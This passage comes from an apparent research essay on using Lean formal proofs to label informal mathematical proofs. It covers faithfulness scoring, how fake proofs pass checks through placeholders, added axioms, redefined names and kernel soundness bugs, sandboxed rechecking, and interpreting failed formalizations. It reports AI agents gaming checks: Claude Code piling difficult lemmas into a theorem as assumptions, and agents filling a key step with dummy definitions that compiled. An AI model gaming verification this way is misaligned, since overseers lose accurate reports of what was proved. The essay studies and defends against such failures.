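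Suppose the obligation is "k is even" and the formalizer writes "k(k + 1) is even". The assumptions match, so S_prem is 1, but the conclusion has changed, so S_conc might be 0.25. If the judge gives 0.25 for the inference and 1 for the other four overall ratings, S_hol is 0.85 and S is √(1 × 0.25) × 0.85, or about 0.43. Taking the square root of the product lets perfect assumptions make up for a wrong conclusion less than a plain average would. The scores for the direction of implication, the placement of assumptions and the conclusion must also each reach the threshold.

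Statements that fail go back for revision. If one passes, a prover has ten minutes to prove it or, if the inference looked suspicious enough, to refute it. A timeout counts as inconclusive, since a sound step can also fail in Lean. In one case the step concluded that a = 4/3, and Lean proved that this was inconsistent with the earlier equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, which give a = 8/5. Wang and colleagues' explanation beside the Lean theorem gives 4/5, an arithmetic slip that does not affect the theorem.

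They tested the system on GPT-4o's proofs for 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory and 200 university problems, and compared it with GPT-5.4 judging each proof directly. A verdict is exactly right if the grader accepts a correct proof or identifies the first wrong step of an incorrect one.

| | GPT-5.4 judging directly | FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad: exactly right | 72.29% | 81.43% |
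| Olympiad: correct proofs rejected | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 |
| Olympiad: incorrect proofs accepted | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 |
| University: exactly right | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| University: correct proofs rejected | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 |
| University: incorrect proofs accepted | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |

Mathematics PhD students supplied the labels, so this tests a Lean-assisted grader against experts. It supports using local Lean checks for labelling only indirectly, by showing that verdicts based partly on them agree with experts more often. FaithSieve's correct-or-incorrect verdicts were better than those of GPT-5.4 alone only because it rejected fewer correct proofs. That is useful in a grader, but the greater worry in labelling is that flawed proofs pass, and the Lean evidence made no measurable difference to how often that happened.

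Extra computation probably does not explain the gain, although the system used about 137 times as many tokens as direct judging in a test of token use. Taking the most common of five GPT-5.4 judgments on the university problems reached only 76.0%. In a control with a smaller model, using as much computation as FaithSieve on repeated judgments produced no gain.

Lean evidence without the faithfulness check may be worse than none. When Wang and colleagues relaxed the check, exact accuracy on the olympiad problems fell to 70.86%, slightly below direct judging. They also loosened a second confidence threshold in that version, so the faithfulness score may not account for the whole drop. Exact accuracy fell to 60.86% when they kept the check but examined whole steps instead of small inferences. In an audit of 135 statements, experts judged 20 unfaithful, and the check had accepted 13 of them.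 Most of the statements it accepted were faithful, but mainly because most of the 135 were faithful to begin with.

### How finely to compare the two proofs

To check that a Lean proof follows an informal one, we have to decide which pieces of the Lean proof to compare with the prose. Mehta, Lu and colleagues studied this in *Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning*, using 100 homework proofs from a linear algebra course at Berkeley. Their system first states each of the student's assertions as a Lean lemma, then proves the lemmas. A model judge decided which student steps had a match in the Lean proof (preservation) and which Lean steps had a match in the student's proof (non-dilution). The judge compared whole lemmas, the smaller claims inside their proofs, and Lean's record of what remains to be proved after each command.

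| Unit of the Lean proof | Student steps with a match | Lean steps with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmas | 71.9% | 79.3% |
| Claims within a proof | 76.3% | 40.5% |
| State after each command | 41.0% | 10.4% |

Moving from lemmas to smaller claims preserved slightly more of what the students wrote, but well over half of those claims had no counterpart in the student's proof. Moving from claims to the state after each command preserved much less, perhaps because such a state seldom resembles a sentence anyone would write. Mehta and colleagues' conclusion that finer units capture more content therefore holds only for the first move.

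For labelling, it seems right to require the lemmas and the author's claims to match in both directions. Every claim should have a lemma, and a lemma with no counterpart in the prose needs an explanation. The proof of a lemma will normally contain material that isn't in the prose, and the researcher has to decide how much of it to allow.

### A rule for filling in

Every informal proof omits steps. "(2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1" skips some algebra, which Lean's `ring` command can supply, and this would not normally be called a repair. Gui and colleagues used a much stricter standard for the justifications they deleted, counting any derivation as a repair even if it took one short command. That standard suits their experiment because the original author had thought the deleted reasoning worth stating. An ordinary proof has no fuller original to compare it with, and almost every proof would fail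 under that standard.

Whether Lean's automation can prove a step within a time limit is a poor test of whether to allow that step, because what is easy for automation is not always easy for people, and vice versa. The *LeanSide* prover needed extra lemmas for some student proofs that had earned full credit, while a single command can prove an inequality that a student was supposed to work out. Automation also improves, so the same time limit would produce more lenient labels each year.

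*LeanSide* and the scaffolding study both use the marking scheme instead. If the Lean proof of one student claim covers two or more items in the scheme, Mehta and colleagues treat the claim as too large a jump. On 50 submissions, this rule raised the system's agreement with human markers from 57.1% to 62.1%. The gain is modest and comes from a single problem, but the rule judges the size of a gap by its mathematical content rather than by the length of the Lean code.

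A researcher could combine these ideas in a rule fixed before formalization starts:

1. Translate every claim in the proof, including every stated reason, as its own formal statement, even if it is false. Correct a misprint only if later lines use the corrected version, and record the change.
2. Fix these statements before anyone tries to prove them.
3. Prove each claim from the premises that the author cites. If the author cites none, allow the theorem's assumptions and all earlier claims. Treat the theorem itself as the last claim.
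4. Between claims, add routine calculation and at most one standard result from a list agreed in advance. Don't add a new construction, induction or division into cases.
5. If a claim needs more than this, record a gap and leave it open.

Under this rule, the flawed proof about odd squares is incorrect because "k is even" is false. If the author had written "k(k + 1) is even" without a reason, the proof would pass as long as the fact about consecutive integers is on the list. In a first course on proofs, that fact may be the point of the exercise, in which case it should not be on the list. The proof with less explanation does better because a grader should object to a false claim but overlook a missing routine fact. The published proof by Charikar and Pabbaraju, which Li and Zhang repaired, is also incorrect under the rule because it contains a false claim, even though the theorem is still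 true.

The limit of one standard result is somewhat arbitrary. The researcher can relabel a sample with a limit of zero or two and report the grader's error rates under each limit. If the rates change a lot, they depend mainly on how strict the researcher chose to be.

Someone also has to compare the formal claims with the author's sentences, but that person doesn't need to know Lean. *LeanSide* uses back-translation, which turns the formal claims back into prose. Students who couldn't write Lean proofs read this prose and agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps and 87% of the faithful ones. They were checking their own proofs, so they knew what they had meant, and someone checking another person's proof might do worse.

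The researcher can estimate how much silent repair remains by planting errors, as Cornish and colleagues did. The researcher would insert false reasons into some correct proofs, mix them with the rest, and count how many of the altered proofs still get the label "correct". If 5 of 50 do, the repair rate for errors of that kind is about 10%, with a confidence interval from roughly 4% to 21%. The planted errors should include false reasons for true steps, because changing a number usually makes the step itself false, and a false step is much harder for a prover to pass by accident.

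## Making sure that an accepted formal proof is a real one

Lean can report success on a file that does not prove the theorem it appears to prove. The usual cause is a leftover placeholder, an added axiom or a changed definition, but in 2026 people also found several bugs in Lean's kernel. A fake proof can lead to a flawed argument being labeled "correct", and a sound argument can be labeled "incorrect" because of a fake disproof of one of its steps.

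### Placeholders, axioms and reused names

When formalizers state every claim first and prove it later, they can easily leave a `sorry` behind. Here is the flawed proof about odd squares again, with the false claim that k is even as a separate lemma:

```lean
lemma k_is_even (n k : ℤ) (hk : n = 2 * k + 1) : Even k := sorry

theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (hn : Odd n) : ∃ m, n ^ 2 = 8 * m + 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn
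  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := k_is_even n k hk
  exact ⟨2 * j ^ 2 + j, by rw [hk, hj]; ring⟩
```

Suppose the proof of the theorem `odd_square` has no gap of its own but cites a lemma that nobody can prove. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor puts a double blue check mark beside such a theorem even when the lemma contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms odd_square` reveals the `sorry` because it lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other lemmas, and Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`.

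The same command exposes added axioms. If the formalizer declares "k is even" as an axiom instead of a lemma, the warning about `sorry` disappears, but the new axiom appears in the list. Lean has three standard axioms: `propext` makes statements equal if they imply each other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty type, and `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in the quotient. A proof that depends on any other axiom should not count towards a label.

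The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds a check that the build includes the file with the main theorem. If it doesn't, the project can compile without errors no matter what that file contains.

A list of axioms doesn't show whether the words in a statement still have their usual meaning:

```lean
namespace Homework
def Even (_ : ℤ) : Prop := True
theorem even_sum (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
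    Even (m + n) := trivial
end Homework
```

This theorem's statement has the same text as the faithful translation, but `Even` now refers to a local definition that every integer satisfies. Custom notation can change a statement's meaning in the same way, so checking that the text hasn't changed is not enough.

A better safeguard is to write the target statement before anyone starts on the proof, in a separate file that imports only trusted libraries. The tool comparator can then check that the finished project proves that statement and not a different one that looks similar. When the label depends on the author's intermediate claims, those also need to be written in advance and checked in the same way.

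### A clean environment and a second checker

Building a Lean project runs code, because tactics (proof-writing commands such as `omega`) are programs and a project can define its own. That code could add a theorem without sending it to the kernel, or tamper with the computer that runs the check. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This caution is reasonable even for a model that translates homework, because a model that keeps trying until Lean accepts something may find a loophole by accident.

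lean4checker passes the compiled proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that bypassed the kernel the first time. Comparator offers stronger protection by building the project in a sandbox, exporting the proofs as data and checking the data outside the sandbox, where the project's code can't interfere. It can also run nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent checker written in Rust. The researcher still has to trust Lean's logic, the sandbox and the target statement, and to assume that no bug affects all the checkers at once.

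### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and free of `sorry`. The conjecture is that every positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of the checker nanoda. According to the LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar had found the bug and used it in a stunt to publicize his company, which uses a formally verified checker.

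The Tildes user skybrian quotes the main passages of Leonardo de Moura's postmortem in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug was in how Lean's kernel handles nested data types. For example, one can define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees, so that the type "tree" appears inside the type "list of trees". To check such a definition, the kernel replaces the inner type with an auxiliary one. Some types have a phantom parameter, which none of their contents use. The auxiliary type omitted these parameters, so the kernel never checked the expressions supplied for them. An ill-formed expression there could lead to a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, and so of any theorem.

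Nanoda did check that position, but its old version had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a component from a structured object, nanoda did not verify the name of the object's type. Kumar's proof put such an expression in the position the kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the kernel bug was reported.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The Lean developers pushed a fix within an hour and released the corrected version the same day. The kernel now checks phantom parameters too.

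VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) records that the fake proof of `False` used no axioms, so listing its axioms would not have exposed it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warns that the exploit also got past comparator. An up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its code for these data types was ported from the kernel. A second checker therefore helps most when it is up to date and shares little code with the first.

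An accidental translation error could not have triggered the bug, because Lean's ordinary front end catches the ill-formed expression. To exploit the bug, an attacker has to write a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel. Reviewers who read the source, including the language model Claude, could also recognize it as an attempt to cheat.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists fixes for the Collatz bug and four other soundness bugs, which could let a false theorem through. The Collatz bug and one of the others affected people who used comparator without an external checker. Patrick Hulin had found another soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*. Version 4.33.0 still had a further bug, which the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* preserves as a test for other checkers.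 Affected kernels repeated that mistake when they rechecked exported proofs, so running the same kernel twice would not have caught it.

By contrast, *Lean4Lean*, a paper on the checker of that name, says that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its entire release history. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, attributes the change to AI models that have become very good at finding bugs, so the kernel has not necessarily become worse.

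### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, described a bug in Lean's native evaluation, which is outside the kernel. The kernel can check a calculation by working through the definitions, but this is slow. With the tactic `native_decide`, Lean instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer without having the kernel check it.

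The bug affected a function that extracts part of a string. If someone asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the function's definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. One could therefore prove in Lean that the result for the string "a truly marvelous proof" was both empty and the whole string. The firm used that contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem, and the proof received blue check marks.

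All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the bug. The developers fixed a related memory problem about three hours after the report and the mismatch itself within five days. Even before the fixes, `#print axioms` could reveal the fake proof, because native evaluation adds its own axiom. A researcher who accepts only the three standard axioms is safe from bugs of this kind, including undiscovered ones.

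This rule also excludes some legitimate proofs, because certain tactics use native evaluation for heavy calculations. The external checkers can't confirm those calculations because they have no access to Lean's compiler. The researcher can ask for another proof of the step, and if none is provided, the informal proof is unresolved.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody can grade

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from those at the negative even integers. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers.

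Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary proof. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the code contains no comments and that Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of the argument. Reading the code at one line per second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half.

Trust in the result therefore depends on the statement and the checkers. The statement is reliable because Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted definition of the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers put this statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matches it.

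Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the other checks. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the project's copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, which rules out altered library definitions. The main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the full proof, and so did con-leche, a checker that Breitner had just finished. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, which directly addresses the summer's kernel bugs.

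On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had examined the exported proof, but according to Maier that run was still unfinished on the morning of 22 November. The discrepancy matters little, because the official kernel had already accepted every file in a separate replay and several other checkers had accepted the export.

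The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and in December it had not decided whether to award the prize. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president said any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete. The Fields medalist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

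Miranda's advice to judge the statement and use Lean to check the proof fits this case well, since there is no published informal argument to grade.

### How much label error this causes

ProverBench contains 199 axiom declarations, so added axioms are common enough to matter. But a single command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so a careful researcher can prevent nearly all the errors that axioms and placeholders would cause.

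The error left after these checks is probably tiny compared with the error from misformalization. In December 2026, Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. But almost every project that looks for unfaithful statements finds some. Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, had AI agents formalize a branch of applied mathematics and concluded that "the risks lie in the statements rather than in the proofs". At one stage, Claude Opus 5 judged that 17 of their 224 formal definitions and statements (8%) did not match the prose. After they reorganized the library, three rounds of review by a newer model found one mismatch in total, so careful work can reduce this error too.

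In the earlier example with 1,000 graded proofs, suppose one fake formal proof causes a rightly rejected argument to be counted as correct. The measured false rejection rate rises from 50/770 (6.5%) to 51/771 (6.6%), compared with 8% for the weak statements in that example.

The comparison could change if a formalizer learned to exploit a bug systematically. One working exploit could corrupt every label in a study, and training a formalizer to get proofs accepted would reward it for finding one. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* predicts that within a year an incorrect proof that exploits such a bug will survive both human and AI scrutiny, though the author has a bet on this with someone who disagrees.

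An easy precaution is to mix some statements known to be false, such as `too_strong`, in with the real ones. If Lean accepts a proof of any of the false ones, the researcher should set aside the whole batch of labels until someone has found out why.

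## Deciding what a failed formalization means

Many attempts to formalize a proof end without a complete formal proof, either because the argument is wrong or because the formalizer failed on a correct argument, which is called an incidental failure. Treating every failure as an error in the proof will make graders look far too lenient, because every correct proof that a grader accepted but the formalizer could not formalize in Lean will count as a false acceptance.

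### How often correct proofs fail

In the classroom trials in *LeanSide*, students wrote 137 linear algebra proofs, and experts judged 56 of them fully correct. The system marked 11 of these 56 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so it failed 27% of the correct proofs. With so few proofs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 40%. The system rarely passed a bad proof.

Suppose that in the earlier example with 1,000 graded proofs, 27% of the correct proofs fail in Lean, at the same rate whether the grader accepted or rejected them. If the researcher labels all of these failures "incorrect", the measured false acceptance rate rises from 35% to 63%. This distortion is larger than any caused by the faulty statements in that example.

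A formalizer that used slower, stronger models would probably do better than 27%. The system used fast models, which are weaker at proving, because students were waiting for feedback. Some of the four "incomplete" verdicts may also be due to the system's strictness, since it calls a proof incomplete if joining its steps takes more than two results from the marking scheme.

The failure rate per step was much lower. The system rejected 40 (4%) of the 1,020 correct steps it had translated faithfully. But one failed step is enough to fail a proof. The students' proofs averaged between eight and nine steps, and if steps failed independently at the 4% rate, about 29% of correct proofs of that length would contain a failure. A correct proof with 50 steps would fail 86% of the time. Real failures probably cluster in the same proofs, which would make these figures too high, but long proofs are clearly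 more likely to fail.

Li and Zhang measured how much the library matters. They had language models make 300 attempts to prove five unpublished theorems in Lean, with or without access to their library, GenLimitLib. The theorems all have proofs. The kernel accepted a proof in 48% of the attempts without the library and 79% of those with it, so the failure rate fell from 52% to 21% with no change in the mathematics. The models could prove the theorems in any way they liked, so these figures don't measure how often a translation of a given argument fails.

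### Where incidental failures come from

The most obvious cause of failure is that the library lacks theory the proof needs. Of the 405 claims Li and Zhang list, 106 have no formal proof in the library. Only 19 of those are the faulty claims mentioned earlier. Another 63 were outside the project's scope, and Li and Zhang note that results about randomness or computability often need Lean infrastructure that may not exist yet. Library coverage varies by field, so these failures are more common in some fields than in others.

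The same thing happens on a smaller scale in *LeanSide*, whose prover relied on lemmas built around the expected solutions. The prover failed on some valid steps because the student had used an uncommon strategy, and on others because the step was true but did not help prove the result.

A formalizer can also use the wrong name or type. It may cite a Mathlib lemma that doesn't exist, or apply a fact about natural numbers to integers. In one of the classroom problems, a student could write P = UΣV without saying what U, Σ and V are. Any reader of the course notes would know they are matrices, but the formalizer could declare them as real numbers, and the step would fail.

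Other failures come from steps that experts find obvious. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that formalizes whole research papers. One of the test papers proves a theorem about chains of integers in which each number divides the next. The proof takes about 62 lines of prose, and the Lean version needed roughly 84 definitions and lemmas. A step described as "a routine calculation" in the proof became about 14 lemmas, and the phrase "an induction gives" became 22 definitions and lemmas. A formalizer with a fixed budget may well exhaust it on such a step, even if a specialist would accept the step at once.

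Finally, the formalizer may have too little time or use it badly. An earlier version of LeanMarathon worked for about twelve days on a paper about infinite sums with irrational values and proved none of the paper's four main theorems. The agents were allowed to give up on a lemma if they expected its proof to exceed a certain number of lines, and they often gave up for this reason. The agent that repaired faulty lemmas also couldn't see the paper, so it invented intermediate results that the paper didn't contain. After Zhang and colleagues changed these two rules and started again, the new version proved all four theorems in about three days.

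### Error messages and error judges

It would be convenient if Lean's error messages showed whether a failure was incidental. Here are two claims from the proofs about odd squares, written with remainders:

```lean
example (k : ℤ) : k * (k + 1) % 2 = 0 := by omega
example (n k : ℤ) (hk : n = 2 * k + 1) : k % 2 = 0 := by omega
```

The first claim is true, and the second, that k must be even, is false. Lean rejects both, reporting that `omega` could not prove the goal and that there may be a counterexample. The first attempt fails only because `omega` doesn't handle products of variables, so it treats k(k + 1) as an arbitrary integer.

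*LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026), which covers basic arithmetic of the natural numbers, nevertheless uses error messages to decide whether students are right. It translates a proof one step at a time and compiles after each step. If Lean reports only that goals remain unsolved, meaning the proof isn't finished, the tutor accepts the step. It treats any other error, including an unknown command or a misplaced symbol, as the student's mistake and stops there.

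Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the mistake may lie in the translation. When they tested this step-by-step method, GPT-4o mini correctly translated 57% of the steps in correct proofs, even with a reference solution, and translated only 18% of those proofs without an error. Some bad translations still compile, so these figures don't show how many correct proofs the rule would reject. GPT-4o mini is now very old, and a current model would surely do better, but the rule would still count any remaining translation errors against the student.

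A tutor can tolerate some of these mistakes because the student can object. In the trials of *LeanSide*, students agreed with the experts on 99% of the feedback that the experts considered inaccurate. When a researcher labels proofs in bulk, the people who wrote the proofs usually aren't there to object.

Even when a step is wrong, the error message may not identify the mistake. The experts in those trials found that 61 of 97 error messages about individual steps (63%) reflected what was wrong. The others often concerned a small proof obligation in Lean that the student had never thought about.

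Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAGENTA*, use a separate model to decide what a failed proof means. Their system solves competition problems by writing an informal solution, translating the problem and answer into a Lean statement, and trying to prove that statement. If Lean rejects the proof, an "error judge" reads the problem, the informal solution, the Lean code and the error message, and labels the failure MATH or SYNTAX. The prover tries again with the same statement and informal solution if the label is SYNTAX, and the system derives a new solution if it is MATH. In one example, the informal solution gave π⁷ where the correct expression was π⁶, and the judge sent the solution back to be derived again.

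This is a better approach than LeanTutor's because the judge considers the mathematics as well as the message. With a small model writing the solutions, the method reached verified answers to all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, while 8 to 16 independent attempts per problem, without feedback, solved only one. On 30 easier problems, the method solved all 30 and independent attempts solved 29. On the problem they missed, the initial answer was wrong, so the resulting Lean statement could not be proved.

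But these comparisons test the whole correction loop and don't show how often the judge's labels are right. A wrong label in Magenta usually leads to one more attempt, while in an evaluation it could lead to a wrong verdict on a proof. The judge also has only two options, and neither is for cases it can't decide.

A more basic objection is that such a judge is itself a proof grader, since it reads an informal argument and decides whether the mathematics is wrong. If its verdict becomes the label, the researcher is again scoring one model against another. An error judge is useful for deciding what to try next, but a MATH label shouldn't be enough to mark a proof "incorrect".

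### A procedure for sorting failures

When a formalization fails, the researcher can work through these steps:

1. Repair the Lean code without changing the mathematics.
2. Retry with more time, a stronger prover or more library support.
3. Try to disprove the step that fails.
4. Ask an expert about any step that remains open.
5. If the expert can't settle it, record the proof as unresolved.

The first step covers errors such as misspelt names and missing type conversions. The formal statements of the author's claims should stay unchanged unless a comparison with the prose shows that one is mistranslated. Otherwise, the repair may change the proof's meaning.

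In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, Ilin (2026) describes supervising AI tools as they formalized a theorem about charged plasma. When a lemma was difficult, the coding agent Claude Code tended to add it to the main theorem as an assumption. This removed the errors, but after a few days the theorem had 42 assumptions. Ilin had to tell the agent repeatedly to prove these facts instead, and the final version has 12. LeanMarathon prevents such additions by automatically blocking any edit to the statement that an agent is trying to prove.

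In the second step, a different system may succeed where the first one failed. The AI prover Aristotle ran for 40 hours on the paper about irrational sums and left two gaps, which LeanMarathon later closed. That run cost about $257 in model fees, so few researchers could afford the same for hundreds of failed proofs. Adding library lemmas often costs less, but the additions must follow the rule about filling in, because a lemma that proves what the author should have proved would turn an incidental failure into a silent repair.

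When the prover hasn't proved a lemma, splitting it into smaller ones may be a better use of time than letting the prover keep running. In Ilin's project, the lemmas that Aristotle proved came back after a median of 9 minutes, while those it returned unfinished took a median of 5.6 hours. If the researcher splits lemmas or extends the time limit, the same rule should apply to every proof in the sample.

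For the third step, the researcher tries to prove the negation of the failing claim. For the false claim about k, this is easy:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ n k : ℤ, n = 2 * k + 1 → k % 2 = 0 := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h 3 1 (by norm_num)
  omega
```

The proof uses the earlier counterexample, n = 3 and k = 1, and `omega` finds the contradiction. The same attempt would fail on k(k + 1), since that claim is true. Trying a few small numbers takes almost no compute, so it makes sense to do this before any retries. Zhang and colleagues have their agents test finite, numerical and boundary cases before attempting any proof.

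The expert in the fourth step should read the author's sentence and its context without seeing the grader's verdict. This takes much less time than marking the whole proof, because the formal work has already narrowed the question to a step or two. But the result is still an expert's opinion and has the same weaknesses as any expert mark. The researcher should record which labels depend on such opinions and report the grader's error rates with and without those labels.

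Some steps will remain open even then, perhaps because the expert can't reconstruct what the author meant. Proofs with such steps are unresolved, and it would be wrong to call them incorrect just because everyone has tried hard, since the LeanMarathon agents also tried hard for twelve days.

### What a disproof says about the informal proof

A disproof is much stronger evidence than a failed proof, but it refutes only the formal statement. Ilin's project shows how large the difference can be. The AI model Gemini DeepThink wrote an informal proof that a plasma in a steady state, under certain conditions, has the same temperature and density everywhere, no electric field and a constant magnetic field. Ilin checked the proof by hand and found that it needed no mathematical corrections. Claude Code translated it into Lean, and the project sent lemmas to Aristotle in 220 submissions.

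| Outcome | Submissions | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 111 | 9 minutes |
| Disproved | 28 | 29 minutes |
| Returned unfinished | 66 | 5.6 hours |
| Failed or never started | 15 | not reported |

About half of the submissions failed in some way, but the project still ended after ten days with a complete Lean proof, so counting failures would have been a very poor way to judge the informal argument.

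Ilin reports that the 28 disproofs exposed faults in the formalization. Some lemmas lacked the condition that a function is measurable (roughly, well-behaved enough to integrate), so they failed for pathological examples such as Vitali sets, which have no well-defined length. The functions in the theorem are smooth, so an author has no reason to mention such cases. Other lemmas overstated how fast certain quantities decay under the electrical force between particles.

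The false decay estimates are more worrying than the missing conditions, because an informal proof that relied on one would have a real error. Ilin's own check is the main evidence that this proof did not. The finished Lean proof establishes the theorem, but the formalizer could have corrected a bad estimate while writing it.

LeanMarathon also produced false lemmas from sound mathematics. An agent working on the paper on irrational sums showed that one formal estimate would imply 1 ≤ 0, because the translation had allowed a factor on the right-hand side to be zero. In its longest run, on the paper about primitive sets (sets of integers in which none divides another), the system attributed 26 of 32 defects to its own translation and 6 to gaps in the paper. A model made these classifications, so they are approximate. Several of the six gaps were compressed steps, such as the "routine calculation",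 that a grader could reasonably have accepted.

But some of the faults that formalization exposes are real. The paper on irrational sums chooses an index R and then uses the bound aₙ ≥ eⁿ for a range of n ending at R + 1. The choice of R guarantees the bound at R + 1 but not at R, where the case under discussion explicitly allows it to fail. An agent noticed this while trying to formalize the step. The system repaired the argument by weakening an earlier lemma, and the theorem still held. Under the rule for filling in, the original proof would still count as incorrect, like the one that Li and Zhang repaired.

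In the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Mathlib maintainer, describes another real error. He had language models write an exposition of a topic in algebraic geometry and gave it to the developers of a formalization tool. The tool found an explicit counterexample to one of the claims. The exposition had described a standard construction incorrectly, and Buzzard had missed the mistake when he read it. He points out that a counterexample is much more useful than a complaint that the argument is hard to follow.

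To decide which kind of disproof it is, the researcher has to check the counterexample against the prose. It refutes the author's claim only if it satisfies everything the author has assumed at that point, including the usual conventions of the field, and the author's sentence is false for it. The pair n = 3 and k = 1 meets both conditions, but a Vitali set doesn't, because the author was discussing smooth functions. If the false lemma has no counterpart in the prose, the disproof is not evidence about the author's argument, and the formalizer needs to formalize that argument another way.

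### The unit-distance disproof

The same argument can fail in one system, pass conditionally in another and pass completely in a third, as OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture did within weeks.

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. He conjectured that for large n the number is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C (Morrison, *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*). The exponent in this bound approaches 1 as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture with a construction that gives more than n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ above 0 and arbitrarily large n. Alon, Bloom and colleagues then published a shorter version that they had checked themselves (*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*). Nine mathematicians signed it, so the argument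 had strong expert support before anyone formalized it.

LeanMarathon failed on this proof. The geometric construction depends on deep results about number fields (number systems that extend the rational numbers), and Mathlib contained almost none of the required theory. The system's rules forbade assuming those results as axioms, so its agents defined a number field as a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. This code compiled and passed the automatic checks but proved nothing about actual number fields. The run stalled because the later geometric steps needed properties that the dummy didn't have.

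If a researcher had counted that failure as an error in the proof, all nine mathematicians would have been recorded as wrongly accepting it. The dummy definitions could have caused the opposite mistake. If the later steps had gone through with them, the proof would have been labeled "correct" based on a meaningless formalization. This is a good reason to have an expert read any definitions that a formalizer creates after a failure.

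Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) reports a different way of handling the missing theory. An earlier version of the company's prover had failed to formalize the argument, but a later one did so in 33,087 lines of Lean by assuming two textbook theorems. The first draft relied on about 30 such assumptions, and later work reduced them to two. Human review mattered because Buzzard found errors in the first formal statements of the assumed theorems.

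For labelling proofs, allowing cited theorems as assumptions seems a better policy than LeanMarathon's ban. An informal proof may cite a standard theorem without proving it, and a grader normally accepts that. The formalizer can likewise make the cited theorem an explicit assumption of the formal statement. The proof then adds no axioms, and the reader can see exactly what it depends on. An expert has to check that the assumption matches the textbook theorem, since a misstated one may be false and could be used to prove almost anything.

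On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization with no such assumptions. According to Buzzard's Xena Project post, Alexeev directed the OpenAI model Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Mathlib, which took nine years to write, has 2.3 million. Buzzard ran the code and found that it contained proofs of hard theorems in global class field theory, the part of number theory that the disproof needs. In 2025, he still thought formalizing this theory was a fantasy.

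The complete formalization shows that the conjecture is false. Before using it to label OpenAI's written argument "correct", a researcher would still have to compare the two, claim by claim, because a formalization can refute the conjecture by a different argument. For example, *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, an entry in the Lean package index Reservoir, presents a complete formalization, with no `sorry` or extra axioms, of a one-page disproof by L. Alpöge. That disproof refutes the conjecture as stated above but gives a weaker bound than OpenAI's.

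An unresolved label should include the date, the Mathlib version, the formalizer and the step where formalization stopped. Someone with a better prover or a larger library can then resume from that step and recalculate the grader's error rates if the label changes.

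## Which mathematics can be labelled and the bias that follows

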